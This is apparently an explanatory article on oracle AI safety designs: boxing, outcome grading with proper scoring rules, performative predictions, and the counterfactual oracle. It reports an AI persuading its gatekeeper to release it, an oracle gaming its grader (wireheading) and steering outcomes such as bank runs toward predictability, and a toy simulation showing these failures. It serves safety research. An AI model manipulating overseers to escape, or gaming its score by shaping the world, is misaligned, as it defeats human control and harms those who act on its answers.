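# Oracle AI graded by later outcomes: safety designs and their limits

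## What an oracle AI is and how a program can grade it without knowing the answer

An oracle AI is a system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It doesn't run machines, send email or move money, and people decide what to do with its answers. Researchers who worry about AI systems far more capable than their makers have discussed the idea since at least 2005, because an oracle seems to offer a way to use such intelligence without handing over control. In one group of designs, the program that rewards the oracle doesn't work out the right answer itself. It stores the oracle's prediction, waits for the event, and scores the prediction against what happened.

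An oracle is normally kept in a box, a set of physical and software barriers that leave it a single output channel. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use "oracle" for a system boxed in this way, which can affect its surroundings only by answering questions over that channel.

### The case for a system that only answers

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2005) gave an early version of the argument for oracle AI in a mailing-list message, *Re: Passive AI*, comparing two goals a programmer might have to specify. One is to remake the world as humanity would want it on reflection. The other is to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using only specified circuits and sources, and print it on ten pages. The second looks much easier to specify. Users could also ask such a system how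 to proceed with more ambitious AI before building any.

Michael Wilson, to whom Bostrom was replying, had already raised the lasting objection that an oracle asked for a plan of action can reshape the world through whoever carries it out. Bostrom granted that the people asking the questions would hold great power, but he thought the realistic alternative was worse, since the same people would presumably build a world-transforming AI directly.

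Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the proposal at length and criticised the existing methods for controlling such a system. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the clearest argument for building oracles. It argues that libertarians, communists, nationalists and Kantians would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each group would have to give it their own values, but they would all describe a safe oracle as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. The specification for an oracle can leave out most of what people disagree about, so it should be far shorter than one for a safe autonomous AI.

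That argument is about the length of a description. Something with a short description can still be hard to build into a machine, and "answers accurately" must be defined in much more detail before a program can reward it.

### An oracle that talks its way out

Confining an oracle AI does not protect people from the answers themselves. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes informal experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and another person played its gatekeeper, who would earn $10 for refusing to release it. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release the AI in three of five attempts. Five role-plays are weak evidence, but they show that a person with a reason to refuse can still be persuaded, and a superhuman system would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky.

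The early literature proposed many countermeasures. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists physical containment, removing anything the system could use to move objects, limiting output to yes or no, simulated worlds, and resetting the system after every question. The companion paper to *Thinking inside the box* judged that engineers already had a fair idea of how to implement the physical measures, and that there was more room for progress on motivation, meaning what the system is built to pursue.

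Armstrong and O'Rourke model this problem as a simple decision. The oracle has just received a question and must choose one output from a list *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. Each ordinary output ends the process and gives the oracle some reward, a number that it acts to maximise. The output *e* leads, through some form of persuasion or trickery, to the oracle's release, which gives more reward than any other result. A reward-maximising oracle therefore chooses *e*.

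Nobody knows how persuasive a future system could be or how careful its users would be, so Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that some message would get the oracle released and that the oracle can find it. They reason that a design that is safe in this case will also be safe in easier ones. The result doesn't require the message to be certain to work. Suppose an honest answer earns a reward of at most 1 and release earns 1,000. A manipulative message that works one time in 500, and otherwise earns nothing, has an expected reward of 2, so the oracle still sends it.

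The argument depends mostly on the assumption that release would give the oracle its highest reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke stipulate this without deriving it, but it is plausible because a system that controls its own hardware may also control its own score. The assumption also suggests remedies. One of their two designs rewards the oracle only when nobody reads its answer, so release brings no reward, and the other removes dangerous outputs from the list of possible answers.

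### Grading by waiting

Removing the reward for escape would be easy if usefulness didn't matter. The operators could switch the oracle off before anyone read its answer and pay it nothing, and it would have no reason to manipulate anybody. It would have no reason to answer well either. Something has to reward good answers, and in the designs of Armstrong and O'Rourke that predict measurable quantities, a simple automatic program does the job. Call it the grader. It works like this:

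1. A person asks about a quantity that the world will later reveal, such as a company's share price in three months, and fixes in advance the source that will report it.
2. The oracle outputs a number, and the grader stores it.
3. The grader waits.
4. When the date arrives, the grader reads the actual value from the agreed source and records it.
5. The grader puts the stored prediction and the recorded value into a fixed formula, pays the oracle the resulting score, and stops.

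The grader needs only storage, a clock, a data feed and some arithmetic, and it can grade an oracle that understands the stock market far better than any human does. Using a program is also safer than using a human judge, because a judge who reads the answer to grade it is one more person the oracle could persuade. The data feed must still be reliable, and Armstrong and O'Rourke claim safety only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic system.

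An episode consists of one question, its answer and its score, and the oracle's reward depends only on the current episode. Without that limit, an oracle could accept a poor score today in exchange for a better position next month, or spread a manipulative message over twenty answers that each look harmless. The reset on Sarma and Hay's list serves a similar purpose by wiping the system between questions. An episodic reward instead removes the incentive to plan across questions, even if the oracle is able to.

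### Two other ways to check an answer

The most familiar kind of supervisor knows the answer or can find it out, like a teacher marking arithmetic. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes a version of this for oracles: ask only questions that people could solve given enough time, draw perhaps a thousand answers at random, and test those exhaustively. The sample gives a good estimate of how trustworthy the system is, however many questions it has answered. The sample must be drawn after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could recognise a test question might treat it differently. The method covers only questions that people could solve, though, and they want an oracle mostly for questions they couldn't.

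A second kind of supervisor cannot find the answer but can check a proof of it. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. For example, the prime factors of a large number may be very hard to find, but anyone can confirm them by multiplication. The essay *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes an oracle based on this principle. A person states a theorem in formal language, the AI writes a proof, and a checking program reads the proof, outputs a single bit for "correct" or "not correct", and throws the proof away. The AI cannot create a valid proof where none exists, so it can only withhold a proof it could have given or, unless the box conceals the timing, choose when to deliver one. The essay treats even that as a potentially fatal weakness, since a pattern of refusals could steer people towards some questions and away from others.

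Certificate checking now works at a scale that would have seemed implausible when Sarma and Hay proposed computer algebra systems and theorem provers as starting points for safe mathematical oracles. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. The Chinese science news site 科学网, in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), reports that the Lean community confirmed the proof within 24 hours. Dozens of researchers compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the logic. The community also ran a separate comparison to make sure that the code proves the standard Riemann hypothesis and not a similar statement. Confirmation did not depend on anyone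 reading the prose version, which runs to more than 250,000 pages and remains unpublished.

No such certificate exists for tomorrow's weather. An oracle can give excellent reasons to expect rain, but nothing it writes today can prove that rain will fall, and the same is true of share prices, elections and epidemics. Outcome grading can handle these questions because it compares the prediction with what later happens. The protection is weaker, though, because a proof checker stops a bad answer before anyone relies on it, while users may have acted on a prediction months before it is graded. Outcome grading protects them only by giving the oracle a reason, when it answers, to avoid the lower reward that a bad answer would earn. The choice of formula in step 5 therefore matters a great deal.

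### Why the honest report scores best

Weather forecasters faced this problem first. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that under a badly designed scoring scheme, a forecaster may find it easier to study the scheme than the weather, and may forecast something other than what he expects. Brier's remedy was to collect forecasts as probabilities and penalise the squared distance between the forecast and what happened.

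A scoring rule with the property Brier wanted is now called proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition, in which S(P, Q) is the average score a forecaster expects from reporting P while believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's actual belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a version for single numbers, in which the best report is the expected value of the unknown quantity. The two versions agree for a yes-or-no event. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, for example, the expected value is the probability of rain.

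Suppose the oracle's internal estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and the grader scores its report as minus the squared error, −(report − outcome)². Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Report | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |

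The expected score for 0.7, for instance, is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. Shading the report towards caution costs 0.04, and so does shading it towards confidence by the same amount. For any report *o*, when the outcome has mean μ and variance σ²,

expected score = −(*o* − μ)² − σ².

Here μ is 0.7 and σ² is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second term comes from uncertainty in the outcome itself, so the oracle can reduce only the first, which is zero when *o* = μ.

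Some reasonable-looking formulas don't reward honest reports. Suppose the score were minus the absolute difference between report and outcome. An oracle that believed the chance of rain was 0.7 would then score −0.42 on average by reporting 0.7, and −0.30 by reporting 1. Under that rule, it would report 1 whenever it thought rain more likely than not.

Squared error is one of a large family of scoring rules. Armstrong and O'Rourke take any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* and set the score to *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*), where *o* is the oracle's answer and *F* is the outcome. If μ is the expected value of *F*, the average score is the height at μ of the line tangent to the curve at *o*. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so the highest average score is *g*(μ), which the oracle gets only by answering μ. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the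 formula gives the squared-error rule plus *F*², which doesn't depend on the oracle's answer.

At no point does the grader find out that 70% was the right number. It sees rain or no rain. On a dry day the honest forecaster scores −0.49 and a colleague who shrugged and said 0.5 scores −0.25. The incentive works on what the oracle expects before the event, and any judgement of its skill has to come from many episodes together. Brier's paper includes a small example with ten actual forecasts, in which rain fell three times. They earned a penalty of 0.19, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, while repeating "30%" every time would have earned 0.42. (Brier adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the figures relative to the table above.)

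All of this assumes that μ and σ² are fixed properties of the weather, which the oracle's forecast cannot change. Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on the same assumption when they ignore the leftover *F*², because a term the oracle cannot influence doesn't affect its choice. Most of the literature on scoring rules makes this assumption without stating it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace an explicit statement of it to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which required that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever asks for the forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, include the same condition in their claim that proper scoring rules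 reward honesty.

Rain meets the condition because a forecast doesn't affect the weather. A share price may not, because investors could react to a prediction from an oracle with a good record and move the price. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Armstrong and O'Rourke with first raising this concern for oracle AI. Once people read the report and act on it, μ can depend on *o*, and the calculation above no longer singles out the honest report.

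## What goes wrong when the answer can change the outcome

Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the chances of the event it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. The traffic forecast is self-defeating because announcing it pushes the outcome away from what was predicted. A self-confirming prediction is correct once people have heard it, even if it would have been wrong had it not been announced.

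A forecaster can have such effects without any skill. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered 201 people the same choice five times. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system's supposed prediction was that the person would take Box B alone, and nothing if it was that the person would take both. The predictions were actually fixed, with some participants facing "both boxes" in every round and the rest facing "only Box B". The share of correct predictions still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, mainly because of participants who kept finding Box B empty. Those participants could earn $1 by taking Box A as well, so the rise may owe more to ordinary learning than to faith in AI. In either case, a grader that compared predictions with choices would have recorded an improving forecaster.

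### Why a correct public prediction usually exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that authoritative economic forecasts were bound to fail, because publishing one would lead people to act in ways that changed the economy. Two papers gave a formal counter-argument in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* analysed a market price, and Herbert Simon's paper analysed election polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or towards whoever is behind (an underdog effect). Both concluded that at least one possible prediction will still come true after everyone has heard it, as long as people's reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

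The proof is short when the prediction is a single number. Let μ(*o*) be the average outcome after the oracle announces *o*, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct public prediction is a fixed point of μ, a number for which μ(*o*) = *o*. The gap μ(*o*) − *o* cannot be negative at *o* = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at *o* = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. If μ is continuous, the gap must therefore equal zero for some *o* from 0 to 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this by observing that nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without either lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal.

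Suppose a published poll that puts a candidate at *o* leads to a vote share of 0.66 − 0.2*o*, because some voters side with the underdog. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 54%. If the pollster announces 50%, the candidate gets 56%, and the announcement matches the result only at 55%.

The theorem guarantees that such a number exists but gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the need for much of that knowledge. The forecaster publishes predictions, watches what happens, and corrects its errors with a standard learning algorithm. After *n* rounds, it picks at random one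 of the forecasting rules it has used. The average gap between prediction and outcome then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, even though the forecaster does not know the reaction curve in advance.

Continuity is a more doubtful assumption. Perdomo gives the example of a school whose counsellors give extra attention to students with a predicted probability below a fixed cut-off, so a small change in a forecast can make a large difference to a student. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces John Muth's theory of rational expectations, a foundation of later economics, to the 1954 proofs, but also cites the objection that continuous reactions are so unlike social life that the proofs rarely apply. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless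 it uses a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo gives a simple case in which no single forecast is correct. Announcing any probability up to 0.5 makes the event one percentage point more likely than announced, and announcing anything higher makes it one point less likely. A forecaster can still be right on average by choosing at random between 0.5 and a number just above it.

### Several correct predictions of the same event

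Where correct predictions exist, there may be more than one. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect others to do so, and the chance of a run after the AI announces *o* is

μ(*o*) = *o* − 1.5(*o* − 0.1)(*o* − 0.6)(*o* − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these predictions is correct once published, but only 10% and 90% are stable. If the newspaper announces 70%, the chance becomes 71.8%, and repeated updating would raise the forecast to 90%. Starting from 50%, the forecast would fall to 10%.

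For there to be several fixed points, reactions must amplify the announcement. Between one fixed point and the next, the outcome rises by exactly as much as the announcement does. If every change in the announcement moves the outcome by less than that change, there can be only one fixed point. Purely self-defeating reactions can't produce several either, because a falling curve crosses the diagonal at most once. Palacio-Vera explains the contrast by how people respond to one another. Drivers avoiding a jam do the opposite of what they expect others to do, while depositors in a bank run do the same as everyone else. If everyone in a group copies the others, a fully believed public forecast can be correct even when the forecaster could not have made a correct private one, because the announcement determines what everyone does.

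An oracle facing several correct answers must pick one. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when any of the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would come true if her investors read it. Heitzig sees the danger in the rule for picking an answer, because that rule decides what happens to the startup on grounds the question did not supply. The influence itself is not the problem for Heitzig, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, object that telling the oracle to pick whichever answer is best for humanity brings back the task of specifying human values, which people had hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

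### The reward for a predictable world

Outcome grading supplies a rule of its own. Once people act on the answer, both terms of the expected squared error depend on it:

expected loss = (*o* − μ(*o*))² + σ²(*o*).

An oracle's expected squared error is its squared bias, which is zero for any self-confirming prediction, plus the variance of the outcome after the announcement. An oracle that takes its influence into account can lower this error by choosing an answer that makes the outcome less variable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means making good predictions about the world as it already is.

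The bank example shows how much difference this makes. For a yes-or-no event with probability μ, the variance is μ(1 − μ), so the squared-error rule gives these results:

| Announced chance of a run | Chance after the announcement | Squared bias | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

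A forecast of a 10% chance of a bank run scores the same as a forecast of 90%, although the bank is probably safe after the first and probably ruined after the second. The oracle scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This is slightly false, but it frightens enough depositors to make the outcome easier to predict, and the drop in variance improves the score far more than the small bias lowers it.

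The same problem arises with other reaction curves. At a fixed point the squared bias is zero, its minimum, so a very small move away adds almost nothing to it. The variance usually has a slope there, so a small move in the right direction reduces it. The oracle therefore gains by moving its answer slightly, unless the variance is flat at exactly that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for strictly proper scoring rules: if a smooth reaction curve is drawn at random, under mild conditions, then almost surely no answer strictly between 0 and 1 is both correct and best-scoring. This holds even when only one correct prediction exists. In Perdomo's more extreme, discontinuous example, the forecast that is right on average, near 0.5, has an expected loss of about 0.25, the worst possible for any announcement in that example. Announcing 0 or 1 makes the outcome 99% certain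 and reduces the loss to 0.01.

Human forecasters face the same incentive. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) models a forecaster who minimises squared error while a policymaker uses the forecast to steer the economy towards a target. The forecaster doesn't know exactly how strongly the policymaker will react. A more extreme forecast provokes a stronger reaction, which makes the outcome more volatile, so the forecaster does best by reporting something milder than the unbiased prediction.

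Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare a model of forecasters who allow for their own influence with the inflation forecasts in the Green Book, which the US Federal Reserve's staff prepared for the committee that sets interest rates. Those forecasts were consistently too high or too low for long periods, and the direction of the error changed over the decades. In the late 1980s, a forecast one percentage point higher went with inflation about one point higher. By the mid-2000s, higher forecasts went with lower inflation. The pattern fits the model, but Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu do not claim that it rules out other explanations. Economists had earlier attributed it to irrationality or to a preference for erring in one direction.

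A staff economist can shade a number by a few tenths of a point. Rubi and Johannes worry about what a much more capable oracle could do with the same incentive. They observe that human life is fairly chaotic, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile superintelligence. How far an oracle could push in that direction depends on what it may say and who is listening. The formula for the loss includes neither factor. It shows only that more predictability means a better score, even when the predictability comes from harm.

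A trained system may not act on an incentive in its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden when the learner acts as if it were absent, and warns that a change in the training method can make the learner start acting on it. Since a learner can ignore an incentive, it might be possible to build an oracle that never takes its own influence into account. Armstrong tested that idea, among others, in a simulation.

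### Four oracles in a toy world

In 2019 Armstrong wrote a program in which an oracle repeatedly outputs a number *o* between −5 and 5 and then observes an outcome. Its loss is the squared difference between the two. The outcome follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend only on the latest output. The mean is 2*o* + 2 when *o* is at most −1, *o* + 1 when *o* is between −1 and 1, and follows a downward-curving parabola when *o* is above 1. The standard deviation is 0 when *o* is at most −2.5, 1 when *o* is between −2.5 and 1, and *o* when *o* is above 1.

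Armstrong also added a cheat. In a tiny interval around 2.5, the oracle gets a perfect score, whereas the ordinary curve would give it a loss of nearly 9. The cheat stands for any message that earns a high score by hacking the grader or tricking the people around it, which AI researchers call wireheading. These are the important points on the map:

| Answer | Mean outcome | Squared bias | Variance | Expected loss |
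|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| −3 | −4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 (fixed point) | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 (cheat) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (fixed point) | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Apart from the cheat, the lowest loss is at −2.5. That prediction is incorrect, but it is always off by the same half point.

**An oracle that ignores its influence.** This oracle starts with a random number and then announces the average of all the outcomes it has seen, as if it were estimating a fixed quantity. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times, for 10,000 steps each. In 69.3% of runs it settled at 4, the fixed point with the worst loss on the map. In the other 30.7% it fell to the lower limit of −5, and without that limit it would have kept falling forever. The unstable fixed point at −2 separates the starting points that tend to lead to 4 from those that tend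 to lead to −5. Since 70% of possible starting points lie above −2, this roughly accounts for the split. The oracle's answers change the outcome even though it never tries to steer it, and its loss was lower in the early rounds than after it had finished learning.

Armstrong restricted the next oracle to the 11 whole numbers from −5 to 5. It spent the first 1,000 rounds trying each in turn and the remaining 9,000 repeating whichever had the lowest average loss. It settled on −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%. Chance decided between them because both have an expected loss of 1, even though one is an honest prediction of a noisy outcome and the other is a wrong prediction of a steady one.

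When the oracle had 101 allowed answers, in steps of 0.1 instead of 1, the same procedure found the answer at −2.5, which has a loss of 0.25. It also found the cheat at 2.5 and announced only that answer for the rest of the run. About ten trials of each answer were enough, because an answer with no loss and no noise is easy to detect.

**An oracle trained only on overwritten answers.** In each round, the program had a one-in-ten chance of replacing the oracle's answer with 0 before releasing it. The oracle used the same averaging method as the oracle that ignores its influence, but learned only from the rounds in which its answer was overwritten. In those rounds the announcement was always 0 and the outcome had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so the oracle's estimate soon converged to 1. It gained nothing from the cheat, because an answer of 2.5 has no effect once it is overwritten. This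 is a small version of the counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong gives this last oracle's loss as (*o* − 1)², which falls to zero. The full expected squared error is (*o* − 1)² + 1, because the outcome still varies, so the loss can't fall below 1. The missing constant doesn't change the best answer, but it matters when comparing this oracle's loss with the others'. In the nine rounds out of ten when people see the answer, it is 1 and the outcome averages 2. The oracle has correctly predicted the average outcome when the announcement is 0, so its answer is too low by 1, on average, for the people who read it.

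Although it is only one constructed example, the simulation refutes the general claims that an oracle unaware of its influence must be harmless and that a better search for accurate answers must produce more honest ones. It cannot show how often either failure would occur in practice, because Armstrong designed the curve to display them. The 11-answer oracle missed the cheat only because the cheat was at 2.5 and the oracle could give only whole numbers. It would have found a cheat at 3, so a short list of answers protects people only if somebody has kept the dangerous ones off it. The overwritten oracle's success likewise depends on the program's guarantee that an overwritten answer cannot affect the outcome in any other way.

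The toy oracles are also much simpler than the systems that worry Armstrong. They answer the same question 10,000 times in a world that never changes, and they discover by trial and error which answer raises their score by changing the outcome. A system that understood its users well enough could work out such an answer before trying one.

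## The counterfactual oracle: reward only when nobody reads the answer

One oracle in Armstrong's toy world had nothing to gain from the cheat, because it learned only from rounds in which the program overwrote its answer. Armstrong had sketched the full design three years earlier in *Three Oracle designs* (2016), where he called it the "Counterfactually Unread Agent". It later became known as the "counterfactual oracle". Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the oracle's answer, and only then can it earn a reward. It can't tell beforehand which answers will go unread, so its best policy is to answer every question as though nobody would read the reply.

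### One answer and two possible endings

Suppose a pension fund wants to know a company's share price in three months. The protocol of Armstrong and O'Rourke runs like this:

1. The fund states the question and names the source that will report the price.
2. The oracle outputs a number, and a program stores it where nobody can see it.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, with a small probability that the operators chose in advance.
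4. If the device doesn't call for erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the fund read the number.
5. If the device does call for erasure, no human ever reads the number. The grader keeps its copy and scores it against the actual price three months later, which ends the episode.

The draw comes after the answer so that the oracle doesn't know, when it answers, whether anyone will read it. Every answer that someone reads earns zero, so an oracle that knew its answer would be read would have no reason to prefer a helpful answer to a random one. It has a reason to answer well only because the answer might be erased and scored. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, makes the same point in machine learning terms. An erasure means that the operators have picked the episode for training,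 and they pick it after the system has answered. As long as the system can't predict the pick, the same process produces the answers that people read and the answers that the grader scores.

Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer removes the reward for manipulation. In the earlier example, a manipulative message had a one-in-500 chance of winning the oracle's release, where release was worth 1,000 and an honest answer at most 1. With an erasure rate of 1%, an honest answer has an expected reward of up to 0.01. The manipulative message gets no reward in a read round, even if it fully persuades the reader, because the oracle's reward is already final. In an erased round, nobody reads the message and it scores badly as a forecast. The honest answer therefore has a slightly higher expected reward, but only if the oracle's goals don't extend beyond the current episode. Whether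 training would produce such an oracle is a separate problem.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the design as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram contains two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. The answer affects the first copy, but the reward depends on the second, so no path of arrows leads from the answer through people's behaviour to the reward. Operators have only one world, so they have to alternate between rounds in which people read the answer, which can then change the world but not the reward, and rounds in which the answer is erased and can change only the reward.

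### Deriving the best answer

Let *E* be the event of erasure, and let *I*ᴇ equal 1 when erasure happens and 0 when it doesn't. If *F* is the quantity in question and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward is

*R* = *I*ᴇ · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule from the general family given earlier, *S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). Write *p* for the probability of erasure, which must be the same whatever the oracle answers. The reward is zero in all other cases, so

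expected reward = *p* × [*g*(*o*) + (E(*F* | *E*, *o*) − *o*)*g*′(*o*)].

The term E(*F* | *E*, *o*) is the average outcome given that an erasure happened and that the erased answer was *o*. If nobody saw the answer, its content should make no difference to the share price, so

E(*F* | *E*, *o*) = E(*F* | *E*) for every *o*.

We call this fixed number *m*. The oracle is now like the weather forecaster, because its answer can't change the average it is trying to predict. A proper scoring rule therefore makes the best answer *o* = *m* = E(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* when nobody reads the prediction.

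With squared error, the expected loss is now *p*[(*o* − *m*)² + *s*²], where *s*² is the variance of the outcome after an erasure. For an oracle with readers, it was (*o* − μ(*o*))² + σ²(*o*), and the problem was that μ and σ² depended on the answer. The variance still adds to the loss, but no answer can reduce it. When depositors could read the forecast, predicting that a bank run was certain scored best because it frightened them into withdrawing their money. Now no depositors read the forecasts that are graded, so those forecasts can't cause a run.

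Equal averages are enough for the general family above. They are not quite enough for plain squared error, which also contains the term −*F*². If an erased answer could somehow make the outcome less variable without changing its average, squared error would reward the oracle for doing so. The safer requirement covers the whole distribution:

P(*F* = *f* | *E*, *o*) = P(*F* = *f* | *E*, *o*′) for every outcome *f* and every pair of answers *o* and *o*′.

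The no-influence condition is that, when the oracle's answer is erased, the outcome has the same probabilities whatever the answer was. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states it in this form and expects it to hold if the set-up is well designed and leaks no information. The condition rules out only effects that depend on what the erased answer was. Answers that people read can have any effect, and the erasure itself can matter too, for example if a fund sells its shares because it has no forecast. No scoring formula can make the condition hold, because it depends on storage, wiring and staff, and information about an answer can escape in several ways.

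The oracle gives the answer it would give if erasure were certain, even when it knows there is a 99% chance that someone will read it, because those cases contribute nothing to its reward. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a wider family of designs that modify an agent's reward. Some aim to make the agent behave as if an event, such as someone switching it off, were certain or impossible.

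### Asking for the most likely outcome

An expected value is the wrong thing to ask for when the possible outcomes are names. If three firms are bidding for a contract, the fund wants to know which is most likely to win and how likely that is. Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle give a pair, an outcome *x* and a probability *o*, and pay it

*R* = *I*ᴇ · *S*(*I*ₓ, *o*),

where *I*ₓ is 1 if *x* turns out to be correct and 0 otherwise. They also require *g* to be increasing. Whichever firm the oracle names, its best *o* is that firm's true chance *q* of winning, since the rule is proper. Its expected score, when an erasure happens, is then *g*(*q*). An increasing *g* makes this largest for the firm with the largest *q*, so the oracle names the favourite.

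Ordinary squared error shows why *g* must increase. Suppose the firms' chances are 45%, 35% and 20%. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the score is 2*I*ₓ*o* − *o*², and honestly reporting a probability *q* gives an average score of *q*². With squared error, the average is −*q*(1 − *q*).

| Firm named | Chance of winning | Expected score with *g*(*o*) = *o*² | Expected score with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
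| A | 45% | 0.2025 | −0.2475 |
| B | 35% | 0.1225 | −0.2275 |
| C | 20% | 0.0400 | −0.1600 |

Under squared error, the oracle does best by naming firm C, the least likely winner, because it can be surest about whether C will win. For a single fixed quantity, the two formulas reward the same answer because they differ only by *F*², which the oracle can't affect. Here the oracle picks the event to be scored, so it can affect *F*². Erasure keeps the oracle from steering the contest, but a badly chosen formula can still lead it to give a useless answer.

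One random draw can also cover a batch of questions. The oracle then receives the sum of its scores on all of them if an erasure happens, and nothing otherwise.

### How often to erase

The erasure rate *p* multiplies the whole expected reward, so changing it from 1% to 50% scales every answer's expected reward by the same factor and leaves the best answer unchanged. The rate also determines how many answers people lose and how much the oracle has to learn from. If operators ask an oracle 10,000 questions at a rate of 1%, they should expect about 100 erasures, usually between 80 and 120. People can read the remaining 9,900 or so answers.

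| Erasure rate | Answers the grader scores | Answers people can read | Error of an average over scored rounds, relative to the 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.32 |

The last column follows from the rule that the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. With ten scored rounds out of 10,000 questions, operators could hardly tell whether the oracle was any good.

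A system that learns from its own record also has to handle thousands of rounds with zero reward. In a discussion thread, *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one commenter points out that these zeros would make up most of the record and could mislead the system so badly that it never learned the right thing. Under squared-error scoring, for example, the highest possible score is zero, so a system that treated these zeros as real scores would conclude that nearly every answer it gave to a reader was a perfect forecast. Another participant proposes skipping the learning step in rounds where someone reads the answer. An ideal oracle that knows the rules would behave the same whether those rounds gave zero reward or were skipped, but an actual training procedure may not.

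Medicine offers a worked answer to the question of how many cases to set aside. Hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment then makes high-risk patients look safer in the records than they would have been. A new score fitted to those records underestimates the danger. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose withholding the score from a random group of patients, whose doctors follow ordinary practice, and fitting the next score to that group alone. If *N* is the total number of patients and *n* the number in the group, the total cost is

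*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*),

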